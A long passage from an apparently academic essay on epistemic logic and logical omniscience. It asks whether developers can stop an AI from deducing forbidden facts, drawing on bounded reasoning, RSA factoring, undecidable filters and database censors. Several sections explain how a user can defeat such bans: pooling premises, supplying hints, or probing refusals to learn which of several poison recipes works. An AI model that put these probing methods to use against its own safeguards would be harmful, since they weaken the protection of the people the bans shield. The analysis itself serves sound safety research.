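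Robert Stalnaker, in two papers called *The Problem of Logical Omniscience*, took knowledge to be information that is available to guide what an agent does. Making information available takes work, and deduction is only part of it. The agent also has to find the sentences stored in its memory, which can take a long search. So a model that credits an agent with knowing everything on a list of stored sentences is already idealised, even if the agent never deduces anything. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar complaint about standard Bayesian models of belief, which treat everything an agent has learned as instantly accessible.

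The idealised model is worth tolerating because the alternatives seem to require a theory of how the agent stores and retrieves information. Schwarz would like a more realistic model that does not assume, for instance, that agents store information as sentences, but he doubts that one is possible. Doing without such a theory is an advantage when the agent is an AI, because nobody can list the sentences in a language model's weights. But an agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs has no use for deduction, so the idealised model distorts any situation in which agents reason, as Stalnaker acknowledged.

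Yap defends the model more modestly in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, comparing it to idealised scientific models, such as a frictionless plane, which describe real things usefully while leaving out something that affects them. On this view, it would be a mistake to use the model for a question where the omitted part matters.

Logical omniscience describes what an agent could deduce from its information. It leaves out how much the agent has actually deduced, which sometimes matters a great deal for bans. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, was a consequence of principles that mathematicians already accepted when Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. In the model, those mathematicians knew the theorem all along, but in fact they learned something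 new, as Jago says of the first proof.

The idealised logic is therefore the right tool for checking a ban in the strong sense, where the fact must not be deducible at all. It can't show whether the system has already stored the fact or worked it out. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, argue that nobody can tell what a machine knows from the information written into it without also specifying how it reasons. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four kinds of logic that drop the assumption of omniscience.

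### Philosophers who deny closure

Some philosophers reject the closure of knowledge, holding that even a perfect reasoner can fail to know something that follows from what it knows. The best-known example comes from Fred Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970). You take your son to the zoo and see some animals in a pen marked "Zebras". They look like zebras, and you know that they are. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has disguised to look like zebras. But Dretske thinks you don't know that they are not disguised mules, because you haven't examined them closely or asked the staff, and a disguised mule would look just the same.

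Dretske explicitly sets aside people who fail to notice that one thing follows from another. In his example, you know that zebras are not mules, yet you can know that an animal in an ordinary zoo is a zebra without being able to rule out that it is a painted mule. He explains this by arguing that to know something is to know it against a limited range of relevant alternatives, and in an ordinary zoo a painted mule is not one of them.

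Robert Nozick (1981) reached the same verdict. He argued that you know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false. If the animal weren't a zebra, it would be something like a rhino, and you wouldn't take it for a zebra, so your belief that it is a zebra passes this test. But if it were a disguised mule, you would still believe it wasn't one, so your belief that it isn't a disguised mule fails. Nozick later added that you must use the same method to form the belief in the actual and hypothetical cases, which doesn't change the result here.

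If knowledge isn't closed, this is no help to a developer, even though an AI could then, in one sense, know all the premises of a dangerous fact without knowing the fact itself. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* states the disputed principle as follows: if you know *P*, and believe *Q* because *P* implies it, then you know *Q*. The agent in this principle has already drawn the conclusion and believes it, so the two sides disagree only about whether the belief counts as knowledge. At the zoo, for example, you correctly believe that the animals are not disguised mules, and you would win a bet on it, whether or not you know it.

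Suppose an AI infers that Camila is Wyatt's mother because she is married to his father. If Wyatt had been a child from his father's earlier marriage, the AI would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong, so by Nozick's test it does not know that she is his mother. It can still correctly tell anyone who asks who his mother is. Likewise, a person who obtains a working recipe for a pathogen can use it whether or not the AI's belief in the recipe counted as knowledge.

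Some philosophers hold that an agent should assert only what it knows. An AI that followed this rule strictly would not state conclusions that failed Nozick's test, but it would still believe them and could still act on them.

This escape also doesn't apply to most of the facts that developers want to ban. Dretske's exceptions involve possibilities that we normally assume are false, such as disguises, trick lighting and dreams. He accepts closure for many ordinary inferences, including the step from "*P* and *Q*" to "*Q*". Nozick's test can't fail in the case of 333, because the test depends on what the mathematician would believe if 333 were prime, and there is no possible world in which 333 is prime.

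Anyone who denies closure faces a further difficulty, which resembles the developer's. On Dretske's view, you cannot learn "this is not a disguised mule" by inference from "this is a zebra". But Alspector-Kelly shows how to reach that conclusion in two harmless-looking steps. From "this is a zebra", you can infer "this is a zebra or it is not a disguised mule". Since no zebra is a disguised mule, that sentence is true in exactly the same cases as "this is not a disguised mule", so you can infer that too. Dretske accepted both kinds of step, which makes his account inconsistent as he wrote it. He could restore consistency only by giving up an inference that almost everyone finds obvious. Anyone who denies closure to block a conclusion must also reject a step in every other chain of inferences that leads to it.

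Most philosophers accept closure, the principle that correct inference from known premises gives knowledge. Without it, a person could truthfully say "I know that these are zebras, but I don't know that they aren't disguised mules," which sounds absurd. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, a later paper in Nozick's tradition, applies the tracking test to a person's reasons and keeps closure. A developer doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle the question, because the AI ends up with the forbidden belief whether or not closure holds.

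### Which closure principles survive

Agents who never form the belief pose a more useful challenge. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) ask which closure principles hold for any knower, however slow or forgetful. They want to avoid saying either that agents know everything that follows from what they know, or that knowing one thing never guarantees knowing anything else. The second view is also wrong, because nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late.

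Their solution is to give every statement a topic as well as conditions under which it is true. Knowing one statement guarantees knowing another if the second is true whenever the first is and introduces no new topic. Closure under conjunction therefore holds, so someone who knows that Jane is a lawyer and a fisherman knows that she is a lawyer. Closure under disjunction fails, since knowing φ doesn't guarantee knowing "φ or ψ" when ψ introduces a new topic. Closure under entailment fails for the same reason. If exactly 113 guests came to a ball, the number of guests was prime, but the host can know the first without knowing the second. William III of England may have known that his country could avoid war with France, but he didn't know that it could avoid nuclear war with France, because he had no concept of nuclear war.

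William's ignorance is the kind that a developer would get by deleting a concept. It lasts only until somebody explains the concept, as the user does in Shumailov and colleagues' example of the tiger. And where the concept remains, the basic version of Hawke and colleagues' logic is still very generous about mathematics. In symbols, it implies

(□φ ∧ *K*(φ ∨ ¬φ)) → *K*φ,

where □φ means that φ can be established without observation. Anyone who knows that 333 is either prime or not prime has the topic, and 333 is not prime in any world, so by this formula they know that it is not prime. Hawke and colleagues agree that such results are implausible for hard mathematics. They suggest letting agents consider mathematically impossible worlds, but leave open which repair is best.

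Closure under known implication, the condition that the case against bans relies on, also fails in their account, for a different reason. Mary lives in New York and Fred in Boston, which is further north. Jones may know all three facts and still not realise that Mary would have to go north to see Fred. Hawke and colleagues explain this by dividing an agent's knowledge into separate "frames of mind". If Jones has the three facts in different frames, he may never put them together. Within a single frame, they keep the principle:

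*K*ᵢ(φ → ψ) → (*K*ᵢφ → *K*ᵢψ),

where *K*ᵢ means "knows in frame *i*". So this is the pooling that Jago's list takes for granted, and an agent who hasn't done it can hold both premises of a forbidden fact without the fact.

Hawke and colleagues also deny that merging the frames always produces the conclusion. In their example, Mary knows that her tax return contains no mistakes, because she checked it fastidiously. In another frame, she knows that her very reliable accountant has reported a mistake. She also knows that if the return has no mistakes, the report is wrong. When she puts all this together, she sensibly begins to doubt her own checking and stops believing that the return is free of mistakes, instead of concluding that the accountant is wrong. The accountant was in fact wrong, so Mary has lost a piece of knowledge by reasoning well.

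An AI with strong enough reasons to think a forbidden conclusion false might avoid it in the same way. But Mary avoids her conclusion by giving up a premise, as the closure proof requires. The developer would also have to supply the AI's reasons, which would have to be misleading if the forbidden fact is true.

Separate frames are the only case here in which the agent has the premises and the concepts but lacks the conclusion. The protection is fragile because it depends on nobody bringing the premises together. An AI might have Camila's marriage in one frame and Wyatt's parentage in another, and never connect them by itself. But a user could bring them together by asking whether Camila's husband has any children, and who their mother is.

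## Can a ban hold against a reasoner with limited resources?

An agent can hold all the premises that imply a forbidden fact in one frame of mind and still not know the fact, because it hasn't yet deduced it. Since the 1980s, logicians and computer scientists have built several models of such agents, all of which allow an agent to know *q* and *q* → *p* without knowing *p*. The models differ in why the agent doesn't know *p*, and therefore in what would have to change for it to know *p*.

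### Explicit and implicit belief

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) distinguishes an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that would be true if its explicit beliefs were true. Implicit beliefs include all their logical consequences, as in the standard model, but explicit beliefs need not, because Levesque defined them using situations instead of possible worlds. In a situation, a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible.

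Suppose one of those situations makes *q* both true and false, and does not make *p* true. In classical logic, *q* → *p* means "not *q*, or *p*". The situation also makes *q* → *p* true, because *q* is false in it. The agent can therefore explicitly believe *q* and *q* → *p* without explicitly believing *p*.

This protection is very weak. Any situation that makes both premises true also makes "*p*, or both *q* and not *q*" true, so the agent explicitly believes that sentence. In the Camila Flores example, it believes that either Wyatt is Camila's child, or Camila's husband both is and is not Wyatt's father. The second half is a contradiction, so anyone who reads the sentence can tell that Wyatt is Camila's child.

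The agent also still draws every consequence that the weaker logic of situations allows. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, object that this misdescribes ordinary limited reasoners. A program that generates classical proofs uses the classical rules but misses consequences because it runs out of time and memory, which a different logic doesn't capture.

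### Awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern took up Levesque's distinction in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* and added a requirement that an agent be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Write *K*φ for implicit knowledge, *A*φ for awareness and *X*φ for explicit knowledge. Then

*X*φ ↔ (*K*φ ∧ *A*φ).

The model lists the sentences the agent is aware of. If the list includes *q* and *q* → *p* but not *p*, the agent explicitly knows both premises but not the conclusion.

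It is odd for an agent to be aware of a sentence but not of its parts. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, points out that if awareness of a sentence includes awareness of its parts, explicit knowledge is again closed under known implication. An agent that explicitly knows "if Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child" must be aware of "Wyatt is Camila's child". If it also knows that Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, it knows the conclusion implicitly and, because it is aware of the conclusion, explicitly too. To keep the agent unaware of the conclusion, a developer would also have to remove the conditional, which is one of the premises.

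Economists often use a version in which the agent is unaware of certain basic propositions and of every sentence that contains them. That suits Halpern and Pucella's example of a person who has never thought of some possible outcome of a war. It doesn't suit the 333 example because, if we apply the same idea to words, an agent that is aware of "333", "9", "37" and "times" is also aware of "333 is 9 times 37".

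Without any such condition, the list can be arbitrary, and the model doesn't explain why *p* is missing from it. The protection also ends once the agent becomes aware of *p*, because it has already ruled out every world in which *p* is false and needs no further reasoning. A user can make it aware just by asking whether Wyatt is Camila's child. Even before that, the agent may suspect that it is unaware of something. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) extends the logic so that an agent can know that there are facts it is unaware of, without being able to name one.

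### What an algorithm can answer

In models of algorithmic knowledge, an agent has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The agent knows the sentence if and only if the procedure returns "yes". The procedure may return "yes" for both premises and "?" for *p*, in which case its limits keep the agent from knowing *p*.

Halpern and Pucella illustrate this with an eavesdropper whose abilities Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao specified in 1983. The eavesdropper can split a joined message into its parts and decrypt a message if it has the key, but it cannot break a cipher. If it intercepts an encrypted message joined to the key, it can separate them and read the message. If it intercepts only the encrypted message, it cannot read it, even when the intercepted text and the published details of the cipher together determine the message.

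This is a better model for a ban than awareness because it gives a cause that a developer could investigate. But the guarantee covers only a reasoner that follows the listed procedure. In another of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message but doesn't know what algorithm Eve uses. They suggest that Alice drop the algorithm from her model and instead assign a probability to Eve having read the message. A developer who releases a model's weights is in a similar position, since other people will decide what methods and tools to combine with the model.

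### Worlds that could not exist

The standard model cannot represent a person who is unsure whether 333 is prime, because it has no world in which 333 is prime. Another approach keeps the definition of knowledge but also lets the agent consider impossible worlds, so someone unsure about 333 considers a world where it is prime and a world where it isn't.

Halpern and Pucella find this approach more natural than awareness for questions about primes, because the person really does consider both answers. In their example, an agent curious about three large numbers starts with eight worlds, one for each combination of prime and not prime, though only one of them is really possible. Each number the agent manages to test halves the set, until one world remains. The agent therefore lacks the forbidden fact only until it does the calculation.

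If any collection of sentences counts as a world, the agent may also miss consequences that nobody competent would miss. It could know "*A* and *B*" without knowing *A*. To represent a good reasoner with limits, the model should exclude worlds with obvious contradictions and keep those whose contradictions are hard to find. Bjerring proved in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that this cannot work if every world is complete, meaning that for each sentence it contains either the sentence or its negation. He showed that every complete impossible world is "blatantly impossible", meaning that at most one step of inference leads from it to an explicit contradiction.

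A short chain of premises shows why. Suppose that an agent knows

*q*₁, *q*₁ → *q*₂, *q*₂ → *q*₃ and *q*₃ → *p*.

Deducing *p* takes three steps. To represent an agent that hasn't deduced it, we need a world where all four premises are true and *p* is false. Since the world is complete, *q*₂ and *q*₃ must each be true or false in it. If *q*₂ is false, that contradicts the first two premises in one step. If *q*₂ is true and *q*₃ is false, that contradicts *q*₂ → *q*₃ in one step. If both are true, *q*₃ → *p* gives *p* in one step, although *p* is false. With a chain of a thousand premises, the world would still contain a one-step contradiction between two neighbouring links.

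Bjerring's proof covers all of propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". A complete set of sentences with no blatant contradiction contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation. It also treats each conditional correctly, so "if *A*, then *B*" is missing only when *A* is in the set and *B* is not. If we count each basic sentence as true when it is in the set and false otherwise, we can show, working up from shorter sentences to longer ones, that every sentence in the set is true. The set is therefore consistent, so any complete set that is inconsistent must contain a blatant contradiction. Whether one step is enough to reach that contradiction depends on the agent's rules, but a few steps are enough with most ordinary sets of rules.

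This result doesn't apply to worlds that leave *q*₂ and *q*₃ undecided. But Bjerring and Skipper show that a similar problem arises without worlds. An agent that believes the premises and every trivial consequence of its beliefs must also believe *p*, because it must believe *q*₂, which follows trivially, then *q*₃, then *p*. An AI that always believed every trivial consequence of its beliefs would therefore be logically omniscient.

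So a reasoner with limits must miss something trivial. Jago finds such oversights bizarre, and argues that it is never determinate which trivial consequence the reasoner has missed. Bjerring and Skipper reply with a simple machine that believes *p*₁, *p*₁ → *p*₂, *p*₂ → *p*₃ and so on, and can infer *p* from *q* and *q* → *p* only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is *p*₂, so that is the one it has missed.

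### What the models have in common

Halpern and Pucella review an older result that they credit to Wansing and to Fagin and colleagues. It shows that models based on awareness, algorithms or impossible worlds can each represent an agent that knows exactly the sentences on any given finite list. Any of these models can therefore describe an AI that knows *q* and *q* → *p* but not *p*. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof works only if the agent is allowed to rule out every consistent world, and it does not show how to build such an agent.

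The equivalence also fails when the agent has degrees of confidence. In the awareness models, logically equivalent sentences always have the same probability. If 333 is composite in every world that the agent considers, the probability that it is composite is 1, whether or not the agent is aware of the question. With impossible worlds, the only general restriction is that each probability lies between 0 and 1, so an agent could give 0.9 to both "333 is prime" and "333 is not prime". A developer who wants to describe a reasoner with low confidence in a forbidden fact needs something like impossible worlds. But those models allow so many kinds of agent that they don't predict how long the confidence would stay low.

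### Counting the steps

Bjerring and Skipper's own solution is to record what an agent can infer as well as what it believes. They write *B**p* for "the agent believes *p*", and

⟨*n*⟩*B**p*

for "the agent believes *p* after some *n* steps of reasoning". A step is one application of a rule from a fixed set *R*. An agent that believes *q* and *q* → *p* need not believe *p*, but if *R* contains the usual rule for conditionals, ⟨1⟩*B**p* is true.

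If *p* follows from *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ in *n* steps, and the agent can reach each *q*ᵢ in *m*ᵢ steps, then it can reach *p* in *m*₁ + … + *m*ₖ + *n* steps. For example, an agent that needs one step to reach *q*, two to reach *q* → *p*, and one more to infer *p* from them can believe *p* after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

This explains how someone can immediately answer "yes" to a question they had never considered. The question prompts an inference that moves the agent from a state without the belief to one with it. A user who asks about Wyatt's mother gets the same answer whether the AI already believed it or worked it out on the spot. *Epistemic Logics*, a chapter on this family of approaches, describes states that evolve towards closure but are not closed at any one time.

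Some deductive steps are harder than others. In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (2015), Rasmussen assigns each rule the amount of effort needed to apply it. An agent that knows "not not φ" and "if φ, then ψ" can derive "φ and ψ" by removing the double negation, applying the conditional and joining the results. The total effort is the sum for the three steps. His logic assumes that the agent remembers whatever it learns. A forgetful reasoner might lose an intermediate conclusion before using it, which would make a long derivation harder to finish, but it or the user could write the conclusion down.

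We can now restate the ban as a claim about steps. Let *d*(*K*, *p*) be the smallest number of steps in which the rules lead from the premises *K* to the forbidden fact *p*. The closure proof concerned a reasoner with no limit, so the only safe case was one with no derivation at all. Against a reasoner that can take at most *n* steps, the ban holds if

*d*(*K*, *p*) > *n*.

A ban is much easier to maintain against a reasoner with limited resources than against one without limits. Suppose a fact has three derivations, of 2, 40 and 5,000 steps, which share no premises, and the reasoner can manage 100 steps. The developer only has to delete one premise from each of the two shorter derivations. If a later version can manage 10,000 steps, it can deduce the fact through the longest derivation without being given any new facts.

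The distance also changes when the rules change. Take 8,051, which is the product of two primes. Someone who tries the primes in order, starting from 2, needs 23 divisions to find that 83 works. Someone who knows that *a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) may notice that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so that

8,051 = 90² − 7² = 83 × 97.

A hint can shorten the deduction even more. If a user suggests trying 83 as a divisor, the AI needs only one division. A developer's measurement of how far an AI is from deducing a fact applies only to a particular set of rules and premises, and users can add to both.

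The number *d* counts only the steps in the best derivation, but a reasoner also takes wrong turns, which helps the developer. If it has ten options at each step and only one sequence of six steps works, there are a million sequences to search. Similarly, a single multiplication proves that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, but finding them takes much more work.

Solaki describes two tests by Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets that reflect this difference. They apply to logics in which a claim to know something can carry a record of its justification. The weaker test requires that each fact an agent is said to know have a reasonably short proof. The stronger requires that an algorithm be able to find a proof in reasonable time. Solaki compares noughts and crosses, where it is easy to prove that a strategy never loses, with chess, where no feasible way to do so is known. The rules of chess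 are easy to learn, and they determine the result of best play. For a ban, the relevant measure is the total work of searching for a proof, including failed attempts.

### Confidence before proof

A developer may also care about a fact that the AI strongly suspects but hasn't proved. The standard theory of rational confidence doesn't help here, because it requires the agent's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (Skipper and Bjerring) treats that requirement as another form of logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a theory for reasoners that learn mathematics gradually.

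A reasoner with limited resources can be modeled as setting prices in a betting market on mathematical sentences. Each day it announces a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence on a finite, growing list, and this price is the probability it assigns to the sentence. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover slowly lists the consequences of some axioms, and every provable sentence eventually appears in its output. Traders are reasonably fast computer programs that buy and sell at the reasoner's prices.

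A trader exploits the reasoner if, given what the theorem prover has shown so far, its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm for one, which simulates more of the possible traders each day and sets prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing.

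Such a reasoner may give a provable sentence *p* a low probability for a long time, but the probability must tend to 1. Suppose that the theorem prover reaches *p* on day 500. One possible trader does nothing until then, and afterwards buys a share in *p* whenever the price is below 0.98. By then *p* has a proof, so each share is certain to pay 1, and each purchase makes a profit of more than 0.02 at no risk. If the price fell below 0.98 on infinitely many days, the trader's profit would grow without limit, which is impossible against a logical inductor. So the price must eventually stay at 0.98 or above. The same argument works for 0.99, 0.999 and any other number below 1. (Formally, a trader's orders have to vary smoothly with the price, which changes the amounts but not the conclusion.)

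If the axioms imply the forbidden fact, a logical inductor that keeps them will eventually become arbitrarily confident of it. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. For axioms strong enough to cover ordinary arithmetic, no general formula could, because it would provide a mechanical way to separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no such method exists.

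A reasoner can also become confident in a theorem long before it can prove it. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give each one a high probability by about the time it appears on the list, even if the proofs are far longer. Suppose someone deletes casting out nines from such a reasoner and leaves the rest of arithmetic. It will see many numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 9, and each will be a multiple of 9 itself. Eventually it will relearn the rule from these examples and confidently predict the next case without dividing.

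A logical inductor stays uncertain where it finds no pattern. For example, it settles on a probability of about one in ten that some extremely distant digit of π is a 7, until it can compute the digit. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, and no current AI system is known to be a logical inductor. But the theory suggests that a reasoner with limited resources might remain ignorant of facts that take a great deal of computation and show no pattern it could use to guess them.

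### The factors of a large number

Cryptographers have spent decades looking for facts like that. The best known are the prime factors of a large number. It is easy to choose two large primes and multiply them, but hard to recover them from the product. The product determines them, since every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors.

RSA, an encryption method that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. The owner of a key publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. Anybody can use the product to encrypt a message, and someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. In the standard model of knowledge, everyone who has seen the product and knows arithmetic also knows the primes. Halpern and Pucella mention adversaries who cannot factor large numbers as a reason security research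 needs a different model.

The public number is commonly 2,048 binary digits long, or 617 decimal digits. Its prime factors have about 309 digits each, so trying the primes in order would take more than 10³⁰⁰ divisions. The best published methods are much faster, but still far too slow at that size on ordinary computers. A developer could therefore give an AI the number and all the rules of arithmetic and reasonably expect it not to find the factors.

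The protection covers a very specific fact. It doesn't hide that the number is composite, because there are quick tests for that. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime without finding a single factor. Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors in 1903:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Cole reportedly said that finding the factors took him three years of Sundays, but checking his answer takes one long multiplication. A ban that relies on the factors being hard to find therefore stops working if a user supplies one.

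Most facts that developers want to ban are unlike the primes in cryptography, which are picked at random and are large enough to defeat the known factoring methods. Nobody designed biology so that dangerous facts would be hard to deduce, and Wyatt's parentage can be deduced in one step from two ordinary records. Some hazardous facts may happen to be many steps from their premises, but a developer would have to establish that for each fact, against every method a reasoner might use. Even for factoring, the inventors of RSA had no proof that a fast method was impossible. They relied on many good mathematicians having failed to find one. In 1994 Peter Shor found one for quantum computers, though it needs a much larger and more reliable machine than anyone had then.

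### How the protection expires

In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced RSA to the public. It included a 129-digit product of two primes and a message encrypted with it, and RSA's inventors offered $100 for the solution. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994, a team factored the number and decrypted the message, using computers that hundreds of volunteers lent over the internet.

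The estimate was wrong by a factor of more than a quadrillion because it assumed the methods of 1977. Computers became faster, the internet let people combine them, and mathematicians found better ways to factor. The first two changes raised *n* and the third reduced the distance in steps, while the premises stayed the same.

Something similar happened to the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann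 Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed within a week. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

For generations, mathematicians accepted principles that imply the hypothesis, but no one could prove it. A developer in 2020 who wanted to keep an AI from proving it could have left all of mathematics in place, and the ban would have held for about six years. It would then have failed even though the axioms hadn't changed. A ban on being confident of the hypothesis would have failed much sooner, because by 2020 computers had checked trillions of cases without finding an exception, and many mathematicians already believed it.

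The value of an expiring ban depends on how long the fact stays dangerous. A company that changes its passwords every year only needs to keep each one out of reach for a year, but a method for making a pathogen could be as harmful in twenty years as it is now. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because the developer can't take back the premises once people have downloaded them. Those people can run the model for longer, train it to reason better, or pass what it knows to a stronger system that can finish the derivation.

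## Can reasoning be left intact and stopped only at the forbidden conclusion?

Instead of dropping a premise or disabling all inference, a developer can try to keep everything an AI knows and block only the forbidden conclusion, *p*. This requires a blocker, either a separate program or something trained into the AI, that recognises *p* whenever the reasoning reaches it.

The blocker has to catch any sentence that amounts to *p* or implies it, whatever the wording. A block on "Wyatt is Camila's child" also has to stop "Camila has a son called Wyatt". A block on "333 is not prime" has to stop "the next prime after 331 is 337", which implies this without mentioning 333. To recognize such sentences, the blocker must represent *p*, so the system as a whole still contains *p*. If the developer releases the blocker along with the weights, anyone who downloads them gets *p* too. The developer could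 instead store a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that identifies a text without revealing it. But the fingerprint changes with the wording, so it would catch only one version of the sentence.

A blocker's list of forbidden conclusions can itself reveal them, depending on the fact. A blocker for medical records can list "this applicant has cancer" for every applicant, sick or healthy, so the list reveals nobody's diagnosis. But a list that contains a working recipe for a pathogen gives the recipe to anyone who reads it.

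### Recognising every disguise

No filter can recognise *p* in every form. Let *p* be "Wyatt is Camila's child", and let *A* be any sentence that shares no terms with *p*. If *A* is a truth of logic, then "if *A*, then *p*" is equivalent to *p*. If *A* is not a truth of logic, it is false in some possible case, and *p* can be false in that case too, because the two sentences share no terms. "If *A*, then *p*" is then true while *p* is false, so it does not imply *p*. A filter that could always distinguish these two cases could therefore decide whether any such *A* is a truth of logic, which no filter can do.

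Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every case in first-order logic, whether a conclusion follows from given premises. The course text *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts the result. One proof uses a small theory of arithmetic called Q, which has four axioms for addition and multiplication and three about the next number after a given one. For every computer program, there is a sentence that follows from Q exactly when the program eventually stops. Turing proved that no procedure can predict whether a program will stop for all programs, because someone could write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. A procedure that decided what follows from Q would make these predictions, so it can't exist.

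The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* gives the last step. Q has finitely many axioms, so we can join them with "and" into one sentence, Q\*. A sentence *A* follows from Q exactly when "if Q\*, then *A*" is a truth of logic. A procedure that could tell whether any given sentence is a truth of logic could therefore also tell whether any given sentence follows from Q, and no procedure can do that.

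A filter can still search for a proof that a sentence implies *p*. A long enough search will find a proof if one exists, but the search may never end if none does. The filter therefore has to stop at some point and either release a sentence that might reveal *p* or block one that might be harmless.

In practice, a filter only needs to catch disguised versions of the forbidden conclusion that its users could recognize. This is still hard, because the filter must reason at least as well as its most capable users, including those who have another AI to help.

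### A censor that simulates the user

Database researchers have studied this problem since at least 1983, when Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet published *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets*. The approach, controlled query evaluation, puts a program called a censor between a database and its user. *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) describes a censor that keeps a list of secrets, a list of what the user knew beforehand and a log of its answers so far. Before each new answer, the censor calls a theorem prover to check what the user could deduce.

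Biskup's example is the health record of a patient, Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. The secret is that she has both a low workload and high costs. The user already knows that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs. When the user asks about the arm, the censor truthfully says that it is broken, since a low workload alone is not secret. When the user then asks about the leg, the censor refuses to answer, because a truthful answer would let the user deduce the secret.

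The user never asked about workload or costs. But the user can deduce the forbidden sentence from the premises, so blocking only that sentence would protect nothing. The censor has to withhold a premise instead, and which one it withholds depends on the order of the questions. If the user had asked about the leg first, the censor would have confirmed the broken leg and refused to discuss the arm.

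Researchers call a censor optimal if it reveals as much as it safely can. Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov (2015), in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies*, identify when an optimal censor exists for databases with certain kinds of rules. There may also be several optimal censors, none better than the others, as with Lisa's arm and leg. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids an arbitrary choice by releasing only what all the optimal censors would release. For Lisa, this would hide both injuries. The same overcaution occurs in belief change when an agent keeps only what all the largest safe subsets of its beliefs share, and so loses far more than it needs to.

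### When a refusal reveals the secret

Suppose that the only secret is that a job applicant has cancer, and an employer asks whether they do. A censor that refuses only when the truth would reveal a secret behaves like this:

| Database entry | Refuses only when the secret is true | Refuses in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Refusal | Refusal |
| No cancer | "No" | Refusal |

In the middle column, only applicants with cancer get a refusal, so an employer who knows how the censor works can deduce the diagnosis from it. Biskup and Weibert call this a meta inference in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*. They prevent it by also refusing in some harmless cases, as in the last column. The drawback is that healthy applicants can no longer get a "no".

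The same thing could happen with a chatbot. If it refuses to discuss a poison recipe only when the recipe would work, a user can propose ten and learn which one works from the refusal. To prevent this, the chatbot would have to refuse all ten, including the nine that are useless.

Biskup gives the general rule for a database that has an answer to every question. If the user can already deduce the correct answer, the censor gives it. Otherwise, the censor refuses if adding either "yes" or "no" to the log would imply a secret, and gives the correct answer if neither would.

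This rule guarantees that if the user can't deduce a given secret at the start, they never can. The log never implies the secret, so there is some possible database in which everything in the log is true and the secret is false. With that database, the censor would have refused the same questions, because its refusals depend only on the question and the log, not on the correct answer. It would also have answered the other questions the same way, so the user can't tell that database from the real one.

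The guarantee only prevents the employer from being certain. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) describes a censor for databases with missing entries. It can answer "no" for healthy applicants, but it refuses to answer when the entry is "cancer" or is missing. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 10 have an entry for cancer and 1 has no entry. Then 10 of the 11 refusals, or about 91 percent, are for applicants with a cancer entry. The employer can't be certain that a refusal means cancer, so the guarantee holds, but an applicant can still lose the job because of the refusal.

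### Lying instead of refusing

A censor can also lie by answering "no" whenever the employer asks whether an applicant has cancer. The employer sees no refusal and can't tell the true answers from the false ones. *Declarative foundations of secure deductive databases*, an early formal treatment of secrecy in databases, allowed the database to lie in this way.

But a censor that may only lie can be left with no safe answer. Suppose that having AIDS and having cancer are both secrets, and the employer already knows that the applicant has one or the other. If the employer asks about cancer, "yes" reveals one secret and "no" implies the other. To avoid this, a lying censor has to stop the employer from learning even that the applicant has AIDS or cancer. A refusing censor can confirm that the applicant has one or the other, since doing so doesn't reveal which.

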